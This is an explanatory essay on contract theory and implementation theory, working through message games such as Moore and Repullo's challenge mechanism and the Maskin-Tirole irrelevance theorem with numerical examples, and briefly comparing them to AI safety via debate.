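# Message games for facts that parties know but courts cannot verify, and what they imply for AI debate

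## What does it mean for a fact to be known but not verifiable?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how people can bind themselves to future conduct, and much of it concerns who can prove what. Economists call a fact observable but non-verifiable when the parties to an agreement know it but cannot prove it to the court that would have to enforce the agreement. One way around this problem is a message game, a procedure of reports and replies that the parties write into their contract so that each does best by revealing what they know. AI safety researchers have proposed a similar procedure called debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human who knows less than they do.

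*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) uses an example from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore about a buyer and a seller of a single good. The good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if its quality is low. Production costs the seller nothing, and both parties can see the quality when it is time to trade. They would like the price to equal the good's true value to the buyer.

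Suppose the contract says "pay 14 if quality is high." The quality is high, but the buyer insists that it is low and pays only 10. If the seller sues, the judge hears two conflicting accounts from people who would each say the same thing whatever the truth was, and has no other evidence to decide between them. The clause therefore helps the seller only if the buyer chooses to honor it. If the judge could see the quality, the contract could tie the price directly to it and nothing more elaborate would be needed, as Maskin and Moore (1999) point out in *Implementation and Renegotiation*.

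Courts may be unable to verify a fact for different reasons. Maskin and Moore have in mind subjective information, above all preferences. The 14 in the example is of this kind, since it is what the good is worth to this particular buyer. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, suggests that governments reward inventors with patents, even though a prize would in principle be better, because people may not trust a judge to put a value on an innovation. The judge might be incompetent, have little reason to become informed, or collude with one of the sides.

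### The hold-up problem

The harm begins before any dispute reaches court. Suppose that, before any trade, the seller can spend 3 on effort that turns a low-quality good worth 10 into a high-quality good worth 14. The effort is worthwhile because it adds 4 in value. If the price matched the true value, she would make the effort, since she would end up with 11 instead of 10. Under a fixed price of 12, she is paid the same either way, so she saves the 3 and doesn't make the effort.

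Having no contract at all does not help. The two then bargain once the good exists. *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2001) considers the case in which each has an even chance of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so each expects half the good's value. A seller who made the effort expects 7 minus her cost of 3, or 4, while a seller who did not expects 5. Her cost is already sunk when they bargain, and the buyer expects to get half of the value her effort added. This is the hold-up problem, in which a party invests too little because they expect the other to take part of the return in bargaining. A seller with all the bargaining power would still invest, but Schmitz notes that no accepted theory predicts which bargaining game people will play.

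Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes the same problem with a power plant and a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in a contract that runs for many years. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver it. The mine's owner can then demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because the plant is next door and hauling coal from anywhere else would be expensive. A plant owner who foresees this may instead build halfway between several mines and accept the higher transport costs.

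Hart's solution is to change who owns the assets. If the plant's owner buys the mine, she can order the manager to dig the better coal, but the manager, now an employee, has less reason to think up improvements because the new owner may take the gains. The message game is a competing solution that leaves ownership unchanged. The problem arises when a court can verify neither the coal's quality nor the effort invested. If the court could verify the effort, the contract could pay for it directly, and neither solution would be necessary.

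### What a court can enforce

The state is everything about the situation that affects what the parties want or what can be done. The example has two states, high quality and low quality. A choice rule assigns an outcome to each state, here "trade at 14" to the high state and "trade at 10" to the low one. A message game, or mechanism, is a set of rules under which the parties send messages, and those messages alone determine the outcome and any payments. The parties write the rules before they know the state, and the same rules must apply in every state.

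A contract based on the parties' reports can be enforced because a court can usually tell that somebody made a report, even when it cannot tell whether the report is true. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, give the example of a club drafting its constitution. No court could order the club to take whatever decision suits its members' real preferences, because outsiders never see those preferences, but a court can enforce a voting procedure and a penalty for not voting.

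Letting the buyer report the quality and pay accordingly is hopeless, because he will always report that it is low. Asking both parties is better. In the game that Schmitz calls "shoot-the-liar", buyer and seller report at the same moment. If the reports match, they trade at the value reported; if not, there is no trade and nobody pays anything. When the quality is in fact high, the payoffs are these, with the buyer's first:

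| | Seller reports high | Seller reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer reports high** | 0, 14 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer reports low** | 0, 0 | 4, 10 |

Economists predict what happens by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, defines as a set of strategies, one for each person, from which nobody has an incentive to deviate alone. Two truthful reports form a Nash equilibrium, because the seller would lose 14 by switching and the buyer gets 0 whichever way he reports. Two false reports also form one. If both report low, the buyer gets 4 and the seller gets 10, and either would get nothing by switching to the truth. The false equilibrium also seems more likely, because reporting low never leaves the buyer worse off than telling the truth and sometimes earns him 4. A seller who foresees this expects 10 with or without her effort, so she skips the effort and saves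 3, and the hold-up problem returns.

Shoot-the-liar thus has an equilibrium with the desired outcome in each state, but it doesn't rule out equilibria with wrong outcomes. Theorists call this partial implementation. Full implementation, as Aghion and colleagues describe it, requires that in every state some equilibrium gives the desired outcome and no equilibrium gives a wrong one. From here on, "implementation" alone means full implementation.

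Not everyone thinks the second half is worth requiring. One can argue that the truth is a natural point of coordination, so people who expect honesty from each other will be honest. Moore and Repullo find this suspect, mainly because the players may all prefer a false equilibrium to the true one. They imagine a manager who designs an incentive scheme for a team without knowing its working conditions, which the employees do know. He wants them to work hard and they would rather shirk, so if the scheme has an equilibrium in which they shirk, it is reasonable to suppose that they will choose it. Schmitz notes, however, that contract theorists often assume the parties can select an equilibrium when they write the contract. That assumption seems fair when the players are also the designers, but it is a poor one when the designer is an outsider whom the players would gladly fool, and the case for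 full implementation is then strong.

### A limit on simultaneous games

No set of simultaneous reports can implement the buyer and seller's rule, because the rule violates a condition that Eric Maskin discovered in the 1970s, now known as Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a rule picks some outcome in one state, and in a second state that outcome has not fallen, relative to any alternative, in anybody's ranking. A monotonic rule must pick the same outcome in the second state. Maskin proved that a game can implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is monotonic.

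The rule "price equals value" violates monotonicity. In the low state, it picks "trade at 10". In the high state, the seller's ranking is the same because she cares only about money. The buyer now values the good at 14, so getting it for certain at a price of 10 becomes more attractive to him relative to any alternative that gives him a smaller chance of the good, and stays just as attractive relative to getting it for certain at another price. "Trade at 10" has not fallen in either party's ranking, so a monotonic rule would still pick it in the high state, but the parties want a price of 14.

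No redesign of the game can remove the bad equilibrium of shoot-the-liar. Take any game with a Nash equilibrium that leads to trade at 10 when quality is low, and let the parties send the same messages when quality is high. The seller has no new reason to deviate, because her preferences are the same. The buyer has none either, because every outcome he could reach by deviating was no better for him than trade at 10 when quality was low, and higher quality only moves trade at 10 up his ranking. The messages that were honest in the low state are therefore still an equilibrium in the high state, where they amount to a joint lie.

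Many ordinary contract rules about who pays how much violate monotonicity, even though the condition seems reasonable for deciding whether a town should build a bridge. If the town should build it, it should still do so when households want it more. Moore and Repullo give an example in which each household is willing to pay 1 for the bridge in one state, while in another the first household is willing to pay 100 and the others are unchanged. If the cost is less than the number of households, the town should build in both states. But a monotonic rule cannot charge the first household more in the second state than in the first, so any rule that ties contributions to willingness to pay violates monotonicity. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a 2016 Bank of England working paper, gives the everyday example of firms that pay more to workers with better outside options.

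With three or more people, monotonicity plus one further, often innocuous, condition is also sufficient for implementation. Implementation is harder with two people, because when their reports conflict, the designer may be unable to tell which of them deviated from the prescribed report.

### Taking turns

What rescues the buyer and seller is the order of moves. Schmitz describes a very plain game in which the seller names a price and the buyer then decides whether to trade at that price. Take a version with only two permitted prices, 13 and 9, each one unit below a possible value so that the buyer gains a little by accepting. With high quality, the game tree looks like this:

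```
Seller names a price
├── 13 ── Buyer accepts:  seller 13, buyer 1
│         Buyer refuses:  seller 0,  buyer 0
│
└── 9 ─── Buyer accepts:  seller 9,  buyer 5
          Buyer refuses:  seller 0,  buyer 0
```

This game still has a bad Nash equilibrium. The buyer plans to refuse 13 and accept 9, and the seller, believing him, names 9. Neither gains by deviating alone. (Maskin's theorem implies that some such equilibrium had to exist, since "13 if high, 9 if low", like the original rule, is not monotonic.) But the buyer's threat to refuse 13 is not credible. If the seller did name 13, the buyer would gain 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so he would accept.

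Backward induction exposes such bluffs. We start from the last move, work out what the person making it would really do, and then step back to the move before. If quality is high, the buyer accepts either price, so the seller names 13. If quality is low, the buyer would lose 3 by accepting at 13, so he would accept only 9, and the seller names 9. The price now follows the quality, and the seller earns slightly more by making the effort, since 13 minus the effort's cost of 3 leaves her 10 instead of 9.

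Strategies that survive this test form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that they are best replies at every point of the game, including points that the players never reach. What the players would do at those points affects what they actually do. When quality is low, the seller never asks for 13 because the buyer would refuse. Economists say that this refusal lies off the equilibrium path, in the part of the game that would follow a deviation.

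The argument depends on two assumptions. The buyer's refusal must be final, even though both parties lose by it whenever the good is worth something to him. The quality must also be common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Under these assumptions, sequential games can achieve much more than simultaneous ones. The price-naming game works only for a rule that gives the seller nearly all of the value, but Moore and Repullo showed that games with a few stages, in which one party may challenge the other's announcement, can implement almost any rule if they can use monetary fines and rewards.

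### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements about the answers. A human judge, who could not have found the answer alone, picks the winner, and each system aims only to win.

The judge is in much the same position as the court. Both must decide who gets what without direct access to the fact that should determine the decision, and both rely on messages from parties who know more and have conflicting interests. In both cases, the designer hopes this conflict will reveal the fact and relies on equilibrium reasoning to predict that it will. Irving and colleagues hope for something close to full implementation. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical question, they hope both systems will try to tell the truth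 in every Nash equilibrium of the game, not just one.

The likeness between debate and message games, however, is an inference from their set-ups. Irving and colleagues develop analogies with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, and with the board game Go. Others have started to look to economics. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes two relevant questions among its open problems. One is under what assumptions debate fails when the systems choose strategically what to reveal. The other is which actions should count as contractible when a person delegates decisions to an AI system that may not share that person's aims.

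## How can a game of announcements and challenges bring out the truth?

In Moore and Repullo's 1988 game, one party reports a fact and the other may dispute the report. If the second party disputes it, the first must choose between two options. The designer picks the options so that a truthful reporter would take one and a liar would take the other.

Aghion and colleagues explain the game using Hart and Moore's example of a buyer and a seller trading a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer. The buyer reports the good's quality because he is the one tempted to understate it.

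### The buyer, the seller and the fine

The contract sets these rules:

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller may accept this, in which case he pays 10 and the game ends. Otherwise she challenges him.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party. He may then buy the good for 6. If he accepts, the seller receives the 6, and the third party passes the fine of 9 on to her. If he refuses, the seller also pays 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides which of the two gets the good.

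The game can end in four ways, with these payoffs:

| How the game ends | High quality: buyer | High quality: seller | Low quality: buyer | Low quality: seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces "high" | 0 | 14 | −4 | 14 |
| Buyer announces "low", no challenge | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Buyer announces "low", seller challenges, buyer accepts at 6 | −1 | 15 | −5 | 15 |
| Buyer announces "low", seller challenges, buyer refuses | −2 | −9 | −4 | −9 |

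The seller's payoff from a false challenge is −9 under the rule that she cares only about the money she receives. Aghion and colleagues also define her payoff as the price alone, but they put this payoff at −4 because they add half the good's value. Both figures are far below the 10 she gets by not challenging, so the difference doesn't affect the argument.

We solve the game backward from its last step. The buyer pays the fine whether or not he accepts the counter-offer, so it doesn't affect his choice. If quality is high, buying at 6 gives him 14 − 6 = 8, while a 50% chance of getting the good is worth 7, so he accepts. If quality is low, buying gives him 10 − 6 = 4, while the 50% chance is worth 5, so he refuses.

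The seller can work this out too. If the buyer announces "low" when quality is high, she challenges, because she then receives 15 instead of 10. If he announces "low" truthfully, she doesn't challenge, because she would lose 9 instead of receiving 10.

At his first move, the buyer expects that if quality is high and he lies, the seller will challenge him and he will end up with −1, while telling the truth gives him 0. When quality is low, the truth also gives him 0, and announcing "high" would cost him 4. So he tells the truth in both states, the seller never challenges, and nobody pays a fine. The price equals the good's value, which gives the seller a reason to make her effort and removes the hold-up problem.

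The game still has a bad Nash equilibrium, as Maskin's theorem requires. In it, the buyer always announces "low" and threatens to refuse any counter-offer, and the seller never challenges. Subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out because the buyer would not carry out the threat when quality is high.

### How large the fine must be

Call the fine F. When quality is high, a buyer who lies ends up paying 6 + F for a good worth 14, which leaves him with 8 − F. Telling the truth leaves him with 0, so the fine must be more than 8. The seller must also want to challenge a lie, which requires 6 + F to be more than 10, and this holds for any fine above 4.

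If the fine were only 5, the buyer would lie even though he knew the seller would catch him. She would challenge and collect 11, and he would accept the counter-offer and pay a total of 11 instead of 14.

The counter-offer must be between 5 and 7. At a price of 4.50, even an honest buyer would prefer buying to the coin toss, and the seller could profit by challenging him falsely. At 7.50, a buyer who had lied would prefer the coin toss, and the seller would lose by challenging him.

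The buyer's choice reveals the quality only if he pays the same fine whether he accepts or refuses the counter-offer. An honest buyer must therefore also pay when the seller challenges him, which may seem unfair. Suppose only a buyer who accepted had to pay. A liar would then get 14 − 6 − 9 = −1 from accepting and 7 from the coin toss, so he would refuse, just as an honest buyer does. An honest buyer is protected because a false challenge would cost the seller even more than it costs him.

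### Test pairs

The counter-offer works because the buyer ranks two outcomes differently in the two states. Let x be half a chance of the good for no further payment, and let y be the good for certain at a price of 6. He prefers x if quality is low and y if quality is high. Moore and Repullo call two such outcomes a test pair and the person who chooses between them the test agent. In symbols, x and y are a test pair for the states θ and φ if some agent i has

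uᵢ(x, θ) > uᵢ(y, θ) and uᵢ(y, φ) > uᵢ(x, φ),

where uᵢ(x, θ) is the agent's utility from x in state θ. Economists also call this a preference reversal.

If the parties can use money, a test pair is often easy to find. The designer looks for two decisions whose difference in value to the agent depends on the state, then sets a price between the values that difference can take. Raising the buyer's chance of getting the good from one half to certainty is worth 5 to him if quality is low and 7 if it is high, so a price of 6 separates the two cases. Moving from no trade to certain trade is worth 10 or 14 in the same two cases, so the contract could instead offer a challenged buyer the good at 12 and cancel the trade if he refuses. A lying buyer would gain 2 from this counter-offer instead of 8, so any fine above 2 would deter him.

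A test pair can use outcomes that nobody wants. Moore and Repullo describe a contract between two firms in which the supplier's cost of producing q units is αq + βq²/2, and each unit is worth 1 to the customer. Both firms know α and β, but a court doesn't. Suppose either α = 0 and β = 1, or α = ½ and β = ½. Producing one unit is efficient in both cases, but it costs the supplier 0.50 in the first and 0.75 in the second. If the contract pays more when costs are higher, the supplier will be tempted to claim the second case when the first is true.

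Asking about one unit doesn't help, because the supplier would take the higher payment in either case. But a second unit would cost 1.50 to make in the first case and 1.25 in the second, so if the customer challenges the supplier's claim, the contract can offer the supplier an extra 1.40 to make one. A truthful supplier would accept because the payment exceeds its cost of 1.25, and a lying one would refuse because its cost is 1.50. Making the second unit would be wasteful, since it is worth only 1 to the customer, but neither firm expects to reach that point.

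Test pairs can exist even when the parties seem to want the same thing in every state. In another of Moore and Repullo's examples, two people share the risk of a joint project, and only they know how much each has earned from it. Each always prefers a larger payment from the other, so a choice between two fixed payments can't reveal their earnings. But Moore and Repullo assume that people become more willing to take a given gamble as they grow richer, so a choice between two risky payments can show whether a person's earnings were high or low.

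Sequential games can use more kinds of reversal than simultaneous ones. Maskin monotonicity requires the reversal to involve the outcome that the rule abandons, and "trade at 10" fails this requirement. In a sequential game, the reversal can be between two other outcomes, as long as earlier moves lead the players to a choice between them. In *Implementation Theory*, Maskin and Sjöström (2002) discuss a similar condition for games in which players avoid dominated strategies, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. They call the condition very weak because neither outcome in the reversal has to be one that the rule would ever choose.

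A test pair exposes a lie, but the game must also make lying unprofitable and reward a correct challenge. A fine can do this, but Moore and Repullo's first example, in which two people exchange goods, works without one. If the first person lied, they pick y, which they like less than the outcome of telling the truth and the challenger likes more than letting the lie stand. If the report was true, the first person picks x, which the challenger likes less than the outcome she disputed.

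### The theorem

To state the result for parties who can use money, let d be a joint decision, such as whether to build a bridge. Agent 1 has utility u₁(d, θ₁) − t₁ and agent 2 has utility u₂(d, θ₂) + t₂. Here θ₁ and θ₂ describe their preferences, t₁ is what agent 1 pays and t₂ is what agent 2 receives. A choice rule f assigns a decision and a pair of payments to each state θ = (θ₁, θ₂). Moore and Repullo show that, if utilities are bounded, then for any such f there is a game g for which

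SPE(g, θ) = {f(θ)} in every state θ,

where SPE(g, θ) is the set of outcomes that subgame-perfect equilibria of g can produce in state θ. In words, the game g implements the rule f.

The game that proves this has two phases. In the first, agent 1 announces his preferences θ₁. Agent 2 either agrees or challenges by announcing different preferences, φ₁. If she challenges, agent 1 pays a fine Δ and chooses between x at price tₓ and y at price t_y. The designer picks these options so that agent 1 prefers the first if his preferences are θ₁ and the second if they are φ₁. If he chooses y, agent 2 receives t_y + Δ. If he chooses x, she receives tₓ − Δ, and the planner who runs the game keeps 2Δ. The game ends after either choice.

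If agent 2 agrees, the second phase repeats the procedure for her preferences with the roles reversed. If neither agent challenges the other, the planner carries out f for the preferences they announced. The buyer–seller game is the first phase with Δ = 9. It needs no second phase because the seller's preferences never change.

Utilities have to be bounded so that a single fine can outweigh anything an agent might gain by lying. This holds automatically when the number of states is finite. The method also extends to larger groups, where each agent needs only one other person who knows their preferences and can issue the challenge. A town could therefore charge households according to how much they value a bridge, provided each household had one neighbor who knew the true figure.

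Moore and Repullo also prove a more general version that doesn't require utility to take this simple form in money. It applies to what they call economic environments, where people always want more of at least one good that can be divided and passed between them, and some milder conditions hold. A game can then implement any choice rule if there are three or more agents. If there are only two, the designer also needs an outcome that both would dislike, such as throwing the good away. They write that "almost any choice rule can be implemented" in such environments, with a game of no more than three stages. The result doesn't cover an election among a fixed list of candidates, because the voters have nothing to divide.

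The games behind the general version are much less natural than the buyer and seller's game. All the agents move at once in each stage, and each announces a whole state, an outcome and a number. If their announcements conflict in certain ways, whoever named the highest number chooses the outcome. Anyone can always name a higher number, so such a conflict is never an equilibrium. Moore and Repullo say they present these games "to demonstrate what is possible, not what is realistic".

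When a rule accepts several outcomes in the same state, the agents may also fail to coordinate on which one to announce. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) notes that the general game isn't designed to prevent this.

Later work established more exactly which rules sequential games can implement. Abreu and Sen (1990), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation: A Necessary and Almost Sufficient Condition*, found a condition analogous to Maskin monotonicity for simultaneous games. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation: A full characterization*, closed the gap between necessary and sufficient conditions for three or more players. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, report that the two-player problem is still open.

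Echenique and Núñez also point out that Moore and Repullo's "almost any" result depends on payments between the agents. Their own game uses no payments, but it implements only one particular compromise. One player proposes a set of policies. The other either picks a policy from it or proposes another set at least as large, from which the first player must pick.

### What the proof relies on

The proof assumes that the state is common knowledge between the parties, so the seller recognizes a lie and the buyer knows that she will. Aghion and colleagues showed that even slight uncertainty can undo the result. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) treats this finding as the main negative result in implementation theory during the period it covers.

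The designer must know what the possible states are and how preferences differ between them, but not which state has occurred. Suppose the contract assumes that a low-quality good is worth 10 to the buyer when it is really worth 13. An honest buyer who faces the counter-offer would then gain 7 by accepting it and only 6.50 from the coin toss. He would accept, and the seller could collect 15 by challenging a truthful report. Preferences must also change with the state. Once the seller has done the work, the cost of her effort no longer affects how anyone ranks the possible outcomes, so the game can test the quality that resulted but not how hard she worked.

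Fines must be large enough to make lying unprofitable, and the parties must be able to pay them. A better test can reduce the fine needed, as the counter-offer at 12 does, but the threat of a challenge does little to deter a buyer with no money from lying.

It also matters who receives the fines. If the buyer refuses the counter-offer, both parties pay 9 and the third party keeps the 18. Giving the seller's 9 to the buyer would ruin the test, because a liar who refused would get his fine back and end up with 7 instead of −1. Letting the seller keep the buyer's fine whether or not the buyer accepted the counter-offer would make false challenges profitable for any fine above 10. With three or more agents, Moore and Repullo can give the money to someone outside the dispute.

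The parties must be committed to outcomes that are bad for both. After a refusal, the coin toss may leave the good with the seller, who has no use for it, even though the buyer would pay for it. The threat of this outcome deters the seller from making false challenges, so the game assumes that the two cannot renegotiate and trade anyway.

Finally, the players must reason backward and trust each other to do the same. Compared with the 10 she could have had, a seller who challenges a lie gains 5 if the buyer accepts the counter-offer and loses 19 if he refuses, so the challenge is worthwhile only if she is at least 79 percent sure that he will accept. Yet accepting raises his payoff by only 1, and he has already made an announcement that the theory predicts he would never make. Moore and Repullo find it "rather compelling" that people will play the predicted strategies when they move in turn.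 Economists have since tested this claim in the laboratory.

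## Why might unforeseen contingencies not matter if the parties can report them later?

The games described so far need a contract that names the good and lists the values it might have. The owners of Hart's power plant and coal mine could not write such a contract, because nobody could list the impurities that might matter ten years later. Many economists thought this was a main reason why real contracts have gaps and why it matters who owns the mine. Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenged that view in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that people care about a physical event only because it affects their payoffs, so a contract can specify payoffs and let the parties fill in the physical details once they know them.

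### A contract that does not name the good

Maskin and Tirole give the simplest case in a footnote. A seller will supply a buyer with one unit of a good. One good, the "relevant" one, will be worth v to the buyer, and the others will be worth nothing. When the parties sign the contract, they do not know which good will be relevant and may not even be able to describe the candidates. The contract therefore provides only that, once both parties know which good is relevant, the seller will describe a good and the buyer will either accept it and pay v or refuse it and pay nothing.

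Tirole applies the same idea to research. Suppose a successful invention would be worth 100 to a manufacturer, and her contract with the inventor sets a price of 80. An inventor who succeeds describes his invention, and the manufacturer accepts it because she gains 20. An inventor who fails can only describe something useless, which she refuses. The inventor therefore earns 80 if he succeeds and nothing if he fails, as he would if the contract had described the invention in advance. Her refusal must be final, as in the price-naming game.

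A single price can prevent a worthwhile trade when the value is uncertain. If a successful invention might be worth either 60 or 100 to the manufacturer and the price is 80, the manufacturer would refuse the invention worth 60, even though handing it over would cost the inventor nothing. To let the price vary with the value, the parties have to report payoffs as well as describe goods.

### Numbers in place of names

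In Maskin and Tirole's general model, the parties first sign a contract and then make investments that no court can verify. Finally, both learn the state, which determines what actions are possible and what each action is worth to each party. The states are indescribable contingencies, meaning the parties cannot write down their physical details in advance, but they can forecast the payoffs.

Suppose the two owners expect that two kinds of coal will be available in ten years. They cannot say how the two will differ, so they call them coal 1 and coal 2. They foresee two possibilities for what each kind will cost the mine and be worth to the plant, and they agree on terms for both:

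| | Coal 1: cost, value | Coal 2: cost, value | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast A** | 20, 60 | 30, 100 | Coal 2 at a price of 65 |
| **Forecast B** | 20, 60 | 50, 100 | Coal 2 at a price of 75 |

In both cases the contract picks the coal with the larger surplus and splits that surplus equally. Maskin and Tirole call this a number-based contract. Formally, it is a function f that maps each pair of forecast payoff functions, v = (v₁, v₂), to a number k and a set of payments y.

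Ten years later, the owners learn that ash is what matters. Coal 1 turns out to be high-ash coal and coal 2 low-ash coal. Maskin and Tirole call this matching a "deciphering key". In symbols, the key σ turns each number k into a physical action σ(k) for which

uᵢ(σ(k), yᵢ) = vᵢ(k, yᵢ) for each party i,

where uᵢ is the party's actual payoff from the action and vᵢ is the forecast payoff from its number.

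A court can't verify the payoffs or the key, so the mine's owner has two ways to cheat. He can claim that forecast B came true when forecast A did, which raises the price from 65 to 75. Or he can swap the key and deliver high-ash coal as "coal 2". The contract needs a game that makes him report both the payoffs and the key truthfully.

### The announcement and the three challenges

Maskin and Tirole first construct such a game for parties who can pay each other any amount and whose payoffs are the value of an action to them plus or minus the payment. They assume that the parties can describe one action in advance, "no trade", which is worth zero to both. The contract f must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

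Let the mine's owner be agent 1 and the plant's owner agent 2, and let P be a large penalty. Agent 1 moves first and announces which actions are feasible, which pair of forecast payoff functions came true, and the key. If he doesn't make a complete announcement, there is no trade and he pays P to agent 2.

If agent 2 accepts the announcement, the parties carry out what f prescribes for it. If she challenges it, he must pay her P. She can choose among three kinds of challenge.

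In the first, she shows the court a feasible action that he left off the list of actions or an infeasible one that he included. They then don't trade, and she keeps the P. This deters him from hiding that low-ash coal exists. It relies on Maskin and Tirole's assumption that a court can check whether an action is feasible once somebody has described it.

In the second challenge, agent 2 disputes what agent 1 announced about his own payoffs. She picks a number k from his list and an amount ε, which may be positive or negative. Agent 1 must then choose between carrying out the action σ(k) without pay and receiving v₁(k) + ε in cash with no trade. If his announcement was true, he prefers the cash when ε is positive and the action when ε is negative. The challenge succeeds if he makes the opposite choice.

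Suppose forecast A came true and he swapped the key, claiming that high-ash coal is coal 2, which costs him 30 to dig. Under the contract, the plant would pay 65 for coal worth only 60, and he would earn 45 instead of 35. Agent 2 challenges the claimed cost and sets ε at 5. He must then either dig the high-ash coal without payment or pay 25 and not dig. He would pay the 25 if the coal really cost 30 to dig, but it costs only 20, so he digs and exposes his lie. Similarly, if he had claimed that low-ash coal cost 50 instead of 30, a choice between digging it without payment and paying 40 would expose him.

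If the second kind of challenge fails, agent 2 pays 2P to a third party. She has already received P, so her net payment is P. In the coal example, P must be more than 75. When forecast B is true and agent 1 says so, accepting gives her 25. If she instead challenged him with a negative ε, she could get him to dig low-ash coal worth 100 to her for nothing. A net penalty of 100 would leave her with 0, so she would rather accept.

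In the third challenge, she disputes what he said about her payoffs. If the price rises with the coal's value to the plant, he may be tempted to exaggerate that value. She announces different payoffs for herself and gives the P she received to a third party, so the penalty gives her no reason to complain. If he accepts her correction, the parties carry out what f prescribes for the corrected payoffs.

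But her correction could also be a lie. Suppose the forecasts had allowed for low-ash coal to be worth 80 to the plant, and she claims this value when the coal is really worth 100. He can counter-challenge. She then pays him P and faces the test herself. He might offer her a choice between the coal for free and 90 in cash. She prefers the coal, which shows that she lied. A failed counter-challenge would cost him 2P, so he has no reason to dispute a correction he knows is true.

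In equilibrium, agent 1 tells the truth and agent 2 accepts. Agent 1 would lose P if he lied about the feasible actions or his own payoffs. If he lied about agent 2's payoffs in a way that left her worse off than the contract intended, she would correct him. A lie that didn't leave her worse off could not make him better off, because f is Pareto-optimal.

### How reports of payoffs restore investment

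*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) uses a simpler game to show that payoffs alone can solve the hold-up problem. Agent 1 spends e₁ on developing a good that will be worth v(e₁) to agent 2. Agent 2 spends e₂ on an input that will reduce agent 1's production cost to c(e₂). The agents cannot describe the good or the input when they sign the contract. Later, agent 1 announces the cost, agent 2 announces the value, and each may challenge the other.

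The contract sets the price at v + c + k, where k is a constant that they choose in advance. If both announcements are true, their payoffs are

agent 1: price − c(e₂) − e₁ = v(e₁) + k − e₁,

agent 2: v(e₁) − price − e₂ = −c(e₂) − k − e₂.

Agent 1 therefore receives the whole increase in value from his spending, and agent 2 the whole reduction in cost from hers, so both invest the efficient amount. The constant k divides the surplus. If efficient investment makes v − e₁ equal to 100 and c + e₂ equal to 40, setting k at −70 gives each agent 30.

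### The irrelevance theorem

Maskin and Tirole's Theorem 1 extends the result to parties who cannot pay unlimited penalties and whose utility need not be the value of an action plus money. It concerns the contract that the parties would choose if they could describe every state in advance and a court could verify which one occurred. The theorem assumes that this contract is Pareto-optimal and welfare-neutral (defined below), that both parties prefer its outcomes to some fallback they can describe in advance, such as no trade, and that it always leaves room to raise or lower each party's payment. Under these assumptions, even if the parties cannot describe the states in advance, there is a game whose subgame-perfect equilibria all give them the same utilities as that contract.

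The proof relies on Moore and Repullo's games, but the parties don't have to design the right one in advance. Once the state is known, agent 1 lists the feasible actions and proposes a game for choosing among them. Agent 2 can object by saying that the list is wrong or by pointing to an equilibrium of the game that gives the wrong payoffs. She may choose any outcome if her objection is correct, but both parties get an outcome worse than the fallback if it is mistaken. Agent 1 therefore proposes a game that works, and they play it.

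Economists call this the irrelevance theorem because it implies that being unable to describe the future does not make the parties worse off. As Maskin stresses, they may still do worse than they would with a fully contingent contract, because a court cannot verify the facts. The theorem assumes that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole prove another version for risk-averse parties who cannot make that commitment, but both Segal, and Hart and Moore, reach much more pessimistic conclusions for risk-neutral ones.

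### What welfare neutrality requires

Suppose that in one future ash is the harmful impurity, and in another it is sulfur. In both, the clean coal costs 30 to dig and is worth 100, and the dirty coal costs 20 and is worth 60. The two futures differ physically, but if we rename the kinds of coal, the owners face the same choices. Maskin and Tirole call such futures equivalent states. A contract is welfare-neutral if it gives each party the same utility in any two equivalent states.

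The formal definition also allows for differences in how we measure utility. States θ and θ′ are equivalent if there is a one-to-one renaming of actions, π, and for each party i there are numbers αᵢ > 0 and βᵢ such that

uᵢ(x, yᵢ, θ) = αᵢ uᵢ(π(x), yᵢ, θ′) + βᵢ

for every action x and payment yᵢ. Multiplying a person's utility by a positive number or adding a constant does not change any choice they would make, even between gambles. Welfare neutrality then requires the contract's utilities in the two states to match after the same adjustment.

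When the states are indescribable, no game can implement a contract that violates this condition. The parties cannot write rules that refer to physical properties nobody could describe at the time. "Carry out the action that agent 1 proposes" is a permissible rule, but "carry out the action that produces the cleaner coal" is not. In two equivalent states, the parties therefore face the same rules and incentives, apart from the names of the actions, so any equilibrium in one state has a counterpart in the other with equivalent payoffs. If the contract called for different payoffs in the two states, at least one of these equilibria would produce the wrong payoffs.

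Tirole identifies two reasons why parties might want a contract that treats equivalent states differently, which are to insure each other and to reward effort. Maskin and Tirole's Theorem 2 rules out each motive with one condition. The first condition is that the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities of money is the same in equivalent states (α₁ = α₂). Neither party then becomes needier relative to the other, so moving money between the two states brings no insurance benefit. The second condition, "unidentified effort", is that knowing which of two equivalent states occurred reveals nothing about how hard anyone worked.

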